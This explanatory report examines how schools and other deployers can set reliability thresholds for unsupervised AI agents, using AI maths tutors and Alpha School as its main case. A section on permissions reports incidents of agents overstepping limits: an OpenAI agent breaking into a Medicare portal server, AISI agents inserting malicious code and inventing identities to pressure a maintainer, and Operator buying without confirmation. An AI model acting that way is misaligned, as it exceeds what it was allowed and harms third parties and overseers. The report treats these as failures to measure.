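# Reliability Thresholds for Unsupervised AI Agents in Teaching and Other High-Stakes Roles

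## What it means for an AI agent to work unsupervised

An AI agent is a language model with tools and a control loop that let it carry out a task in several steps. It works unsupervised when no person reviews its actions before they take effect. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and they can also explain algebra to a child. Whoever approves such a use has to decide how reliable the agent must be before people can stop checking its actions.

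A 14-year-old who is stuck on 3(x − 2) = 12 asks an AI tutor for help. The tutor asks what she has tried, reads her reply, points her to the bracket, sets a similar problem and marks the unit as finished. No adult reads the exchange, either as it happens or later. Whoever approved this arrangement at the school or district needed reason to believe that the tutor would rarely make mistakes and that those mistakes would be tolerable.

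The tutor counts as an agent because it works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A program that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and they do not call it an agent. Each action or message is a step. In tutoring, a step is one message to a student, and a session can easily run to several dozen steps.

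Reid and colleagues also point out that agents work best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In algebra, a computer can verify that x = 6. But the school wanted the tutor for the explanation, and a computer cannot so easily verify that the explanation left the student with the right idea about brackets.

### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do on average or at its best, while its reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it does what it is capable of. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take these four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They argue that an average success rate leaves out most of what a deployer needs to know.

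Suppose a school tests two tutors on ten kinds of algebra problem, with the same number of problems of each kind, and both explain 90% of them correctly. Tutor A is always right on nine kinds and always wrong on the tenth, say inequalities that require multiplying by a negative number. Tutor B gets a random 10% of the problems of each kind wrong.

The school can use A if a human teacher covers inequalities, because A makes no errors on the other topics. It can't divide the work this way with B, because nobody can predict which of B's explanations will be wrong. If B's errors are independent, the chance that it gives twenty explanations without a mistake is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Nearly nine in ten students would therefore get at least one wrong explanation in a session of that length.

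This only favours A if the school knows about A's errors on inequalities. Otherwise, A may well be the worse tutor, because every student learns the same false rule, and a student who doubts it and asks again gets the same answer, which looks like confirmation. B would probably get it right on the second try. So a deployer needs to know how the failures are distributed as well as how many there are, and a single average doesn't show the distribution.

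### Degrees of supervision

Engineers graded the division of work between people and machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and compares it with the car industry's levels of driving automation. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues define in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A school deciding about an AI tutor needs to consider only four arrangements.

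| Arrangement | What the adult does | Can a wrong message reach the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Reads every message before the student sees it | Only if the adult misses it |
| Escalation | Handles the cases that the agent passes on | Yes, unless the agent passed that case on |
| Audit afterwards | Reads some or all of the logs later | Yes, and a correction may follow |
| Nobody looks | Nothing | Yes, and the school hears of it only if someone complains |

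A teacher can hardly approve every message an AI tutor sends in a classroom. If thirty students each receive one message a minute, the teacher has two seconds to review each message. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists meaningless approvals as an open problem for designers. Approving every message would also defeat the purpose of the tutor, which a school buys largely because it does not have a teacher for every child.

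With escalation, the agent is supervised on the cases it passes to a person and unsupervised on the rest, so the arrangement depends on the agent flagging the right cases. A tutor that is confidently wrong about inequalities will not flag questions about them. Auditing is useful, but audited work is still unsupervised, because an adult may not read the log until days after the student has read the message. A buyer who hears that "a human is in the loop" should ask which of these arrangements the seller means.

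Feng and colleagues' scale fits tutoring badly in one respect, because it relies on the user to supervise the agent. Here the user is a 14-year-old who came to the tutor because she did not know the answer. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan allow a reliability "discount" for tools that assist a person, because someone reviews the output. A student reading an explanation is not reviewing it in that sense, so her tutor should be held to the full standard. Even at the observer level, the most autonomous of the scale's five, a person can monitor the logs and has an emergency off switch, so a tutor whose logs nobody opens has less supervision than the scale provides for.

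### Why teaching is high-stakes

The risk in algebra tutoring comes from the effects of many messages and from who receives them, though it is easy to argue for treating it like a low-risk consumer product. A wrong sign in an equation injures nobody, and students forget most individual messages. They also have textbooks, tests and other teachers, and human teachers make mistakes too.

Learners are badly placed to catch an AI agent's errors. *EduWild* (2026) catalogues the ways that teacher-configured chatbots fail. In one example, a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the bot congratulates him. The student is unlikely to notice the bot's error because he already believes the answer is correct. The catalogue also includes bots that reject a valid proof because it differs from the model answer.

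Students can notice some errors more easily than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes annoying errors from convincing ones. If the model rejects a student's correct answer of €0.30 because it expected 30 cents, the student will probably notice. But eight pieces of feedback misleadingly treated ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, as if they had none, and the explanations sounded plausible. The researchers expected convincing errors to do more lasting damage, but they did not measure this. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) raises the related concern that learners take fluent writing as a sign that the content is correct.

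Noticing a mistake does not always lead to distrust either. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a small study of computer science students, participants who thought their tutor had made a mistake rated the tutor lower. But they usually explained the mistake away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. They reported such mistakes equally often for human and AI tutors, five times each, so the leniency is not limited to AI tutors. Because of this leniency, a school cannot rely on complaints to measure how often a tutor fails.

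An agent can also cause harm without making a factual error. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) cites trials in which students with a general-purpose chatbot often just asked it for the answers, skipped the effort that produces learning, and learned less. Every message in such a session may be correct, and the student finishes the homework satisfied. The loss appears in an exam months later, when nobody can trace it to a particular step.

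The students are also minors. They did not choose the tutor, most cannot judge it, and they cannot easily refuse to use it when it delivers their lesson. Some of the adults who decide for them have become wary. The Los Angeles school district has paused students' use of generative AI on school-issued devices for this school year, and Long Beach bars children under 13 from consumer chatbots, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *No homework, textbooks or teachers* (2026). New York's mayor has banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, according to ProPublica's *Texas’ Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool*.

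One model may teach many children. Suppose a tutor sends each student 50 messages a day, and one message in a thousand contains a mathematical error. Each student sees an error about once every twenty school days, a rate that seems tolerable, but a district with 10,000 students gets 500 errors a day. If the errors are scattered like Tutor B's, most will have no lasting effect. If they cluster like Tutor A's, a whole year group learns the same misconception, whereas a human teacher with an odd view of inequalities can mislead only her own classes.

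In Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at Alpha School, argues that the quality of human teaching varies enormously, that good teaching does not scale, and that a company can update software in every classroom at once. Such an update can fix a fault in every classroom, but someone has to find the fault first, and that is harder when nobody reads the messages.

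### Alpha School

Hendrick's employer, Alpha School, is the most prominent case of software delivering academic instruction in late 2026. MacKenzie Price and Brian Holtz founded the private company in Austin, Texas, in 2014. Joe Liemandt, a software billionaire who is now its principal, committed $1 billion to it in 2022 and wants it to reach a billion children. CBS News reported 1,500 students on 50 campuses in *New private school in downtown Chicago using artificial intelligence to teach students*, while a company spokesperson told the education writer Wexler that 42 campuses were open and eight were on the way (*My Visit to Alpha School*). Tuition at most campuses is $40,000 to $75,000 a year.

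Students spend about two hours each morning on reading, mathematics and other core subjects with a program called TimeBack. According to the Los Angeles Times, it tests them with multiple-choice questions, sends them back to earlier concepts when they keep making the same kind of error, and lets them move on once they score above 90%. In the afternoons, they attend workshops on practical skills. The adults in the room, called "guides", provide motivation and emotional support. By an outside estimate, only about a third of them have education training or degrees. The lead guide in Chicago told CBS News, for *This teacherless school says AI can teach students*, that guides do not answer academic questions.

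An adult is in the room, but no adult teaches the lesson, and a visitor could easily mistake the adult's presence for supervision of the teaching. A remote team supervises the content. It builds the curriculum, reviews student data every day and joins a coaching call as a last resort when a student is stuck. In the table's terms, this is auditing with some escalation.

It is unclear to what extent TimeBack is an AI agent. The lessons draw on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but students do not talk to Claude or ChatGPT. Alpha's dean of parents in Chicago told CBS News that the AI makes no decisions about what students learn, while Scientific American describes an AI tutor that adapts to each student and gives live feedback. Charles Tocci, who teaches education at Loyola University Chicago, could not tell from the published material how much of the software is AI. Alpha therefore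 shows that some parents will pay for academic instruction without a teacher, but it provides much less evidence about how a language model behaves over a year of conversations with a child.

404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reports, citing leaked company documents, that AI-generated lessons sometimes do "more harm than good". When Scientific American asked about the investigation, a spokesperson said that Hendrick's team spends its days "poking holes in everything" to improve it. Neither the leak nor the reply gives a rate, such as faulty lessons per thousand, so an outsider cannot tell whether the problem was limited to a few weeks or is ongoing.

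Alpha advertises its test results. It says its students learn at least twice as fast as their peers and score in the top 1% nationally, and Wexler's *The Alpha School Debate* lists further claims, including an average SAT score of 1470. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, who has visited the campuses, says none of these claims has clear external validation. Alpha has not released the underlying data. The growth scores come from MAP, a standardised test that millions of American pupils take, and Andrew McEachin, who helped develop it, says strong scores may reflect who attends the school.

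Wexler reports that The New York Times analysed the MAP data and found that fewer than half of Alpha's students had doubled their rate of learning in both reading and mathematics between autumn 2025 and early 2026. Alpha replied that its claim described an average and was never a promise about each student. That may be a good defence of the advertisement, but it also shows the difference between capability and reliability. The average can double even when a large group of children gains much less, and anyone approving the software for a district needs to know about that group.

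Results from less selective schools are poor so far, although they do not isolate the software's effect either. Texas Preparatory School, an existing charter school (publicly funded but independently run) in Austin, used the program last year, and 21% of its students passed the state tests, ProPublica found. The school then received its third failing grade in a row, so it was already struggling before those scores came in. Alpha's leaders got one charter school approved, in Arizona, and its students did significantly worse than the leaders had predicted. At least nine states have turned down applications for others, according to ProPublica's *Texas Rejected an AI-Driven School’s Bid to Open a Charter*.

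Public school districts are trying the software more cautiously. The Houston, Aldine and Fort Davis districts in Texas told ProPublica that they use it only to supplement ordinary teaching. In Springfield, Massachusetts, officials planned to start a pilot in one sixth-grade classroom at the end of September, despite objections from the teachers' union, which sent a cease-and-desist letter. Matthew Brunelle, who helps run the group of schools involved, told NHPR (*AI curriculum model to pilot in Springfield school, not without teacher pushback*, 2026) that 90% of the incoming sixth-graders were not proficient in reading, and asked why only affluent families should have access to a promising method while public schools wait for years. His argument deserves an answer, because refusing a deployment leaves those children with the teaching they have now. Alpha says that it has given independent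 researchers access to student data and that their work is at an early stage.

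## Deciding what counts as a failure in the role

A failure is an outcome that the deployer has listed as unacceptable, with a stated severity, before the agent starts work. The list has to come first because people argue about results once they have them. Alpha School could answer criticism of its test scores by saying that it had only claimed an average. If a district and the company had agreed beforehand on a minimum that each child had to learn, with anything less counted as a failure, they would not need to have that argument.

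A hypothetical AI tutor teaches mathematics to 500 students aged 13 to 15. Each student has 100 sessions a year, and the tutor sends 10 messages per session, so it runs 50,000 sessions and sends 500,000 messages a year. Later calculations can reuse these round figures.

### From a role to a list of failures

"Teaching mathematics" is too broad to check, so the school first breaks it into tasks: explaining, giving feedback, marking, pacing, deciding when a student moves on, and noticing signs that a child is in danger. For each task, it writes down what the tutor produces, who acts on it and what could go wrong.

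Mathematical errors in explanations and feedback are the easiest failures to list, but even their count depends on what is defined as an error. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* found errors in about 7% of feedback messages, but it deliberately counted anything that might confuse a student in a first statistics course. Counting only false statements would presumably have given a lower rate. A school comparing the error rates of two products should therefore ask what each company counted.

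The list of failures must also include correct messages that do the student's thinking for her. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks whether x = 2. A good tutor asks her to substitute 2 and check, while a bad one tells her that x = 5 and shows the full working.

Teachers will disagree about some of these cases. If the student has already tried four times and is close to tears, showing her the working may be right. So the school needs a rule that two people would mostly apply the same way to the same transcript, such as "gives the full solution before the student has made two attempts". Such a rule will miss subtler kinds of bad teaching, but the school can count violations of it.

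Hazra and colleagues list 48 risks in 11 categories, from over-complex explanations to emotional attachment. The list is a useful checklist for a school, although "reduced curiosity" can't be counted in a chat log. The school should also list failure to help. A tutor that answers every question with another question can fail in this way while never giving away a solution and rarely getting any mathematics wrong.

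How serious a marking mistake is depends on how the school uses the mark. A wrong mark on a practice exercise only gives the student bad feedback, but on a school report it may determine which class the student joins next year.

Pacing failures don't appear in any single message. The tutor could spend three weeks on fractions with a student who understood them on the first day, even though every message is accurate and friendly.

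When the tutor decides whether a student moves on, it can pass someone who doesn't understand the unit or hold back someone who does. A higher pass mark, such as the 90% that Alpha's software uses, lets fewer unprepared students through but holds back more who are ready. The school has to list both mistakes as failures, or the supplier can reduce the listed one by increasing the other.

Noticing danger is the hardest task to check. Suppose a student working on a fractions problem types that she is afraid to go home tonight. A teacher would stop the lesson and follow the school's safeguarding procedure for protecting children from harm. An AI tutor that just sends the next hint has failed, but checking the log for mathematical errors would not reveal the failure. A tutor that reports every gloomy joke is also a problem, because staff who get fifty false alarms a week will not read the next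 one carefully.

### Grading the failures

Rabanser and colleagues describe how safety-critical industries assess the likelihood of a failure separately from its severity. A part that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that fails often but harmlessly.

For a tutor, the school should also grade each failure by whether anyone can undo it and how likely anyone is to notice it. A teacher can correct a misconception about brackets in ten minutes, but only if she knows the student has it. If nobody notices, the misconception may last for years.

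| Class of failure | Example | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Who is likely to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The tutor says that −2(x − 3) equals −2x − 6 | Low for one message, higher if many students get it | Yes, with a correction | A teacher who reads the log, but rarely the student |
| Poor teaching | The tutor gives the full solution whenever the student hesitates | Low for one session, moderate over a year | Partly: the student can relearn the material but has lost the time | Hardly anyone before the next exam |
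| Wrong consequential decision | The tutor moves a student on to simultaneous equations before she can solve linear ones | Moderate to high | Yes in the first weeks, less easily once class placements depend on it | The student or her next teacher, often weeks later |
| Safeguarding failure | A student writes that someone at home hurts her, and the tutor sends the next hint | Very high | Often not | Possibly nobody |

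These grades are judgements about this tutor, and another role would need its own. If the students were nurses learning drug doses, a factual error could be severe even in a single message.

One event can belong to several classes. If the tutor marks a correct answer wrong and then holds the student back a unit because of it, the school should count one failure, in the more serious class. It should also keep a separate total for each class, because one missed disclosure of abuse would be easy to miss in a combined total with hundreds of sign errors.

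### Choosing the unit

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit, such as a message, session or student-year. The choice of unit can change the rate by a factor of several hundred. Suppose each of the tutor's messages has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a factual error. The chance of at least one error in n messages is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Unit | Number in a year | Share with at least one factual error |
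|---|---|---|
| Message | 500,000 | 0.1% |
| Session of 10 messages | 50,000 | About 1% |
| Student-year of 1,000 messages | 500 | About 63% |

All three rows describe the same tutor, which makes about 500 errors a year. A supplier would quote the 0.1%, while a parent might reasonably care more about the 63%.

The conversion fails if the errors cluster. Suppose the tutor gets one topic wrong, and every error falls in a session where all ten messages are wrong. The 500 errors then fill only 50 sessions and reach at most 50 students, or 10%. Fewer students see an error, but each gets a whole session of false mathematics. The school can't calculate failure rates by session or by student from the rate per message, so it should ask the supplier to count those failures directly.

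A single message is usually too short to show whether teaching is poor. Hazra and colleagues tested eleven models and found that the average rate of what they call pedagogical harm rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in longer conversations. They wrote the prompts to provoke failures, so neither figure is an estimate of how often this happens in classrooms. In the longer conversations, the simulated student also pushed the tutor step by step towards bad teaching, which may account for some of the increase. But real students who want the answer also push, and a school that tests only single replies will not find out how the tutor responds.

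For consequential decisions, it is natural to count failures per decision. If the tutor has 500 students and decides 20 times a year whether each should move on, it makes 10,000 such decisions a year, and a 1% error rate means 100 wrong ones.

The school should measure safeguarding failures per disclosure rather than per message. If students tell the tutor about a danger 20 times in a year and it misses every one, its failure rate is 100% per disclosure but only 0.004% per message, which looks excellent. If nobody reads the logs, the school won't know how many disclosures there were, so it has to write realistic ones and test the tutor on them before students use it.

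### Acting outside the agent's permissions

The four classes in the table cover what the tutor tells students, what it decides about them and what it fails to notice. An agent with tools can also do things that have nothing to do with teaching. If the tutor can log in to the school's record system, it might open another student's file, change a mark or email a parent. The list therefore needs a fifth class for any action outside the permissions the deployer gave the agent, even if the action helps with the task.

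In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. It was meant to find public statistics, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. It then found a way to make the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

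OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models were not authorised to do what they did.

The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The government's own systems had not detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

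The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a more serious case in July while running agents based on seven models through a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

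AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had switched off the developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI has confirmed both conditions and says they did not reflect ordinary deployment.

An average success score would not have revealed either case. In AISI's challenge, it would measure how often the agents solved the problem, so a run in which an agent attacked a stranger's software and still didn't solve it would count the same as one in which the agent gave up. The Medicare agent could even have scored well, as long as it returned the right spending figure. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

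AISI's results also depend on whether one counts actions, runs or models. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over ten runs, or 8% of the total. Nine of those ten runs involved one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took such actions in 21% of its 43 runs. Five of the seven models took none in their 44 combined runs. AISI adds that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so they should not be treated as 19 independent events.

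These rates don't predict how often a school's tutor would exceed its permissions. A tutor has no cybersecurity challenge to solve, and a public product would normally have its safeguards on. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents misbehaved in other runs with the necessary instructions.

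Ordinary products have also exceeded their permissions, with smaller consequences. Rabanser and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. The agent spent $31.43 on a grocery order without asking him to confirm, although OpenAI's safeguard required it to ask.

For a tutor, failures in this class range from trivial to very severe. Staff can restore a mark that the tutor changed, but they can't make a leaked file private again. The Medicare case suggests that a school shouldn't expect to notice these failures by itself. The school should count the sessions with a violation separately from the violating actions, since one session may contain many.

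It is also safer for the school to list what the tutor may do, and count everything else as a failure, than to list what it may not do. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A list of forbidden actions would probably not have helped much, as few people would think to forbid an agent from inventing colleagues to pressure a programmer. The tutor might have permission to read the current student's work in this course, write to that student and save the session log. Opening another student's file to find a better example would then be a failure, even if the example is good and the lesson goes well.

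## Setting the failure rate that can be tolerated

A threshold is the highest rate of one class of failure at which a school lets the tutor work unsupervised. The school can set it by comparing the cost of reviewing messages with the losses that review would prevent, by looking at how often people fail at the same work, or by fixing a ceiling that applies however useful the tutor is. For the same tutor, these methods can produce thresholds that differ by a factor of ten or more, so whoever signs the approval should know which method was used.

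### Expected cost

Let p be the share of messages in which the tutor fails, L the loss from one failure and c the cost of reviewing one message. The detection rate, d, is the share of failures that a reviewer catches.

If nobody reviews a message, its expected loss is pL. If someone does, the school pays c for the review and still loses (1 − d)pL on average from the failures that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

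c + (1 − d)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − d)pL from both sides leaves c < dpL, and dividing by dL gives

p > c/(dL)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Below it, reviewing costs more than the failures it prevents.

This example uses the mathematics tutor with 500 students and 500,000 messages a year. It assumes that a review costs £0.25 (thirty seconds of someone's time at £30 an hour) and that the reviewer catches 80% of failures. The losses below are invented, and a school would need to replace them with its own estimates.

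| | Factual error | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per failure (L) | £50 | £100,000 |
| Threshold, c/(dL) | 0.625% of messages | About 3 in a million messages |
| Failures a year at the threshold | 3,125 | About 1.6 |
| Failures that review would catch | 2,500 | 1.25 |
| Loss that review would prevent | £125,000 | £125,000 |

Reviewing every message also costs £125,000 a year, so at the threshold the school breaks even on review. A tutor that makes one factual error per thousand messages is well below that threshold. Its 500 errors a year cost £25,000, and the school would spend £125,000 on reviewers to save £20,000 of that.

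The severe failures are harder to accept. Suppose they are all missed disclosures of abuse, and students make 20 disclosures a year. A tutor at the threshold would miss about 8% of them, and under the formula the school should still save its money. Many head teachers would refuse to approve that arrangement.

A defender of the formula can reply that such a head teacher has shown only that £100,000 is too low. If she would accept one missed disclosure in ten years, she puts the cost of each one at about £1.6 million, and the school should use that figure. The arithmetic is right, but she worked out that figure from a rate she had already chosen without using the formula.

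Review would not solve her problem completely either, because with a detection rate of 80%, a reviewed tutor at this threshold would still miss a disclosure about once every three years. The formula determines only whether to pay for review, not whether the tutor should be talking to children at all.

Setting a separate threshold for each class of failure can also be misleading, because a reviewer checks a message for every class at once and the benefits add up. Suppose the tutor makes factual errors in 0.4% of messages and severe failures in 2 per million. Both rates are below their thresholds, but reviewing a message prevents an average loss of £0.16 from each class, or £0.32 in total, which is more than the £0.25 it costs. The school should add up the losses prevented across all classes before it decides that review isn't worth the cost.

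### What the cost formula leaves out

Factories have used this kind of rule for decades. W. E. Deming, a statistician who worked on industrial quality, derived a criterion under which a factory should inspect either every part or none. Papadakis, an inspection engineer, applied it to several manufacturing cases and found that inspecting every part saved money where the criterion called for it. Deming wanted factories to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of these cases they never reached that point.

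Deming's criterion assumes a stable process and excludes batches made while the process was out of control. An AI tutor is stable only between updates. When the supplier changes the model, the school has to measure the failure rate p again.

Reviewers can also make mistakes, for example by "correcting" a message that was right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this in a rule for checking software that reads financial documents. If items still have an error rate of r after review, review is worth its cost when p > r + c/L. With r at 0.2%, the threshold for the tutor's £50 errors would be 0.7%. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every item, because losses, review costs and reviewers differ.

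The formula treats each failure as a separate event, but a tutor builds on its own earlier messages. If it wrongly concludes that a student understands brackets, its next ten messages will build on that mistake. A threshold that ignores this compounding will be too lenient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models it by letting the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Partial review can then be the cheapest policy, whereas without that growth it is cheapest to review everything or nothing, as in Deming's factories. In one worked case, the expected harm from a single action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. When the harm rises to 80% of the review cost, the best policy is to review 92% of them.

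Review also costs more when staff are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the cost of delaying other work, so the error risk at which review becomes worthwhile rises as reviewers' time becomes scarcer. In a school, a teacher might otherwise spend the thirty seconds helping a student who is stuck. If that raises the cost of a review from £0.25 to £1, the threshold for factual errors rises from 0.6% to 2.5%. Schools with fewer staff would therefore tolerate more errors. That may be an efficient use of their teachers' time, but parents at those schools could reasonably call it unfair.

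The most practical difficulty is that nobody knows p exactly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the time lost when an estimate of p is wrong. In its model, a worker checks an AI draft that may contain an error, and takes five minutes on average to find the error if there is one. A missed error wastes 600 minutes later, while repairing it at once takes 10. Starting to check is worthwhile if the draft has more than a 0.85% chance of being wrong (5 divided by the 590 minutes saved by catching an error).

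A worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who thinks it is ten times its true value loses only 7 minutes. These figures assume error rates high enough for both workers to do some checking. If the same holds in a school, it should use the top of the plausible range for p, because overestimating the error rate wastes less time than underestimating it.

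Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI drafts against company filings. When he gave the reviewer an error rate one-tenth of the drafter's true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when he gave it the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment used one AI model and no people, so it is weak evidence about teachers, but an understated error rate from a supplier could plausibly have the same effect on a busy department.

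### How often people fail at the same work

Many people would call an AI tutor good enough once it fails no more often than a teacher. To apply that standard, a school needs a measured failure rate for teachers. Few such rates exist, and the best data are on marking.

English exam boards monitor their examiners by mixing in answers that senior examiners have already marked. These typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, and the examiner doesn't know which they are. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marking records from summer 2017, nearly all for such answers, in *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for England's exams regulator, Ofqual. They calculated the chance that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would give.

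| Subject | Average chance of the definitive grade on one exam paper |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% |
| Chemistry | 86% |
| Biology | 79% |
| Geography | 60% |
| History | 51% |
| English literature | 51% |
| English language and literature | 45% |

The chance of getting the definitive grade is higher for a whole qualification than for a single paper, because a harsh mark on one paper and a generous mark on another partly cancel out. It ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, candidates had a better than 95% chance of getting a grade within one grade of the definitive one.

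HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* treats these figures as error rates and concludes that more than 1.3 million GCSE grades in a single year were wrong. Ofqual, in a reply to a parliamentary question, says that marking is generally good and comparable with other countries'. They disagree partly about what counts as wrong. Two experienced examiners can give the same history essay different but defensible marks, but the boards record only one mark as definitive. Rhead and colleagues therefore call their measure relatively stringent. In mathematics, where most questions have one right answer, a different grade is much more likely to reflect a mistake.

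Schools can copy the method by having teachers and the AI tutor mark the same scripts without seeing each other's marks, then comparing both sets of marks with a senior examiner's. An AI that agreed with the senior examiner's grade on 60% of history papers would beat the average in the table, even though 60% looks very low by itself.

Figures from appeals are much less useful as a baseline because schools and candidates ask for a review when they suspect a mistake. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviews of summer 2025 papers found marking errors in 198,880 of 513,045 cases (38.8%). At GCSE, only 2.7% of almost 15 million marks were reviewed, according to Tes. The unreviewed papers may contain far fewer errors each, but nobody has checked them.

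There is hardly any human baseline for mistakes in explanations, the most common failure of a mathematics tutor. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* says that reliable data on how often teachers make basic errors in class don't really exist, and guesses that one per thousand "messages" is possible. Craig Barton, head of education at the tutoring company Eedi, writes in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that he made considerably more than five small mistakes per thousand answers as a teacher. However, he is relying on memory, and his company has helped to build an AI tutor.

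The school should compare how many errors go uncorrected, not just how many are made, because classrooms correct some of their teachers' errors. No More Marking points out that when a teacher makes a mistake at the board, two or three puzzled students put their hands up. A student alone with a tutor has no classmates to confirm her suspicion. If a class catches half of its teacher's mistakes and the lone student catches a tenth of her tutor's, the tutor has to make 44% fewer errors to leave the same number uncorrected.

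Matching human performance is a sensible standard only where people do the job tolerably well, and people also fail at safeguarding. The Home Office's *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) cites a national inquiry which found that individuals and institutions had often failed to act properly when a child disclosed sexual abuse. An AI tutor should not be allowed to fail as often. The government responded to those failures by proposing a legal duty to report, which suggests that it considered the human failure rate unacceptable too.

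### Which comparison is fair

A supplier will tend to compare its tutor with having no tutor, and a teachers' union with a good teacher. The choice matters more than it may appear, and a formula from Rowe and Schuwirth (2026), in *Research companion notes*, shows why. They write about training health professionals, and give the net benefit of an AI tutor as

U × [(1 − E) × B + E × W − A]

Here U is the share of students who use the tutor, E is its error rate, B is what a student gains from correct help, W is the effect of wrong help (a negative number if it sets her back), and A is what she would have gained without the tutor. The benefit is positive when

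E < (B − A)/(B − W)

Suppose correct help with a topic adds 10 points to a student's test score and wrong help takes away 20. These numbers are invented too.

| What the student would otherwise have | Gain without the AI tutor (A) | Highest error rate at which the AI tutor is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 33% |
| A written hint | 6 points | 13% |
| A teacher with 30 students | 8 points | 7% |
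| An expert tutor to herself | 9 points | 3% |

The same tutor with a 10% error rate is worth having at home in the evening but harmful when it replaces a teacher's lesson. If the expert tutor adds more than 10 points, no error rate is low enough to justify using the AI tutor instead, since even a flawless one would teach less.

The software should therefore be compared with the help the student would otherwise have had at that time. For homework, that may be a search engine or a friend who is also confused, as Rowe and Schuwirth argue for medical students. For a lesson, it is the teacher who would have been in the room. Springfield's Matthew Brunelle made a version of this argument when he pointed to the incoming students' poor reading. He is right that a school can tolerate more errors when the alternative is weak, but whether the software meets even that lower standard is still an open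 question. The comparison can also change over time. If a district buys AI tutors and then stops replacing teachers who leave, software that began as an addition to teaching becomes a substitute for it.

Rowe and Schuwirth are unusual in proposing numerical thresholds. They would accept error rates of 10–15% for help with concepts, and want accuracy above 95% for safety-critical content such as drug doses. In the example school, a 10% error rate would mean 50,000 wrong messages a year, or 100 per student, whereas the cost formula with a £50 loss allowed about six.

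They can be so lenient partly because they expect students to unlearn most errors. They cite a study in which researchers deliberately gave an AI tutor known misconceptions, and by the end of term its students did no worse on those concepts than other students. But they warn that an AI's errors may be harder to correct than a textbook's, because language models tend to agree with a student who is wrong. They add that nobody has measured the difference.

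They also argue that an imperfect tutor most students use can do more good than an excellent one few open. That may be true of optional study aids. But U multiplies the whole bracket in their formula, so heavier use increases a tutor's net benefit or net harm without changing one into the other. In a compulsory lesson, every student uses whichever tutor the school buys, so popularity can't compensate for errors.

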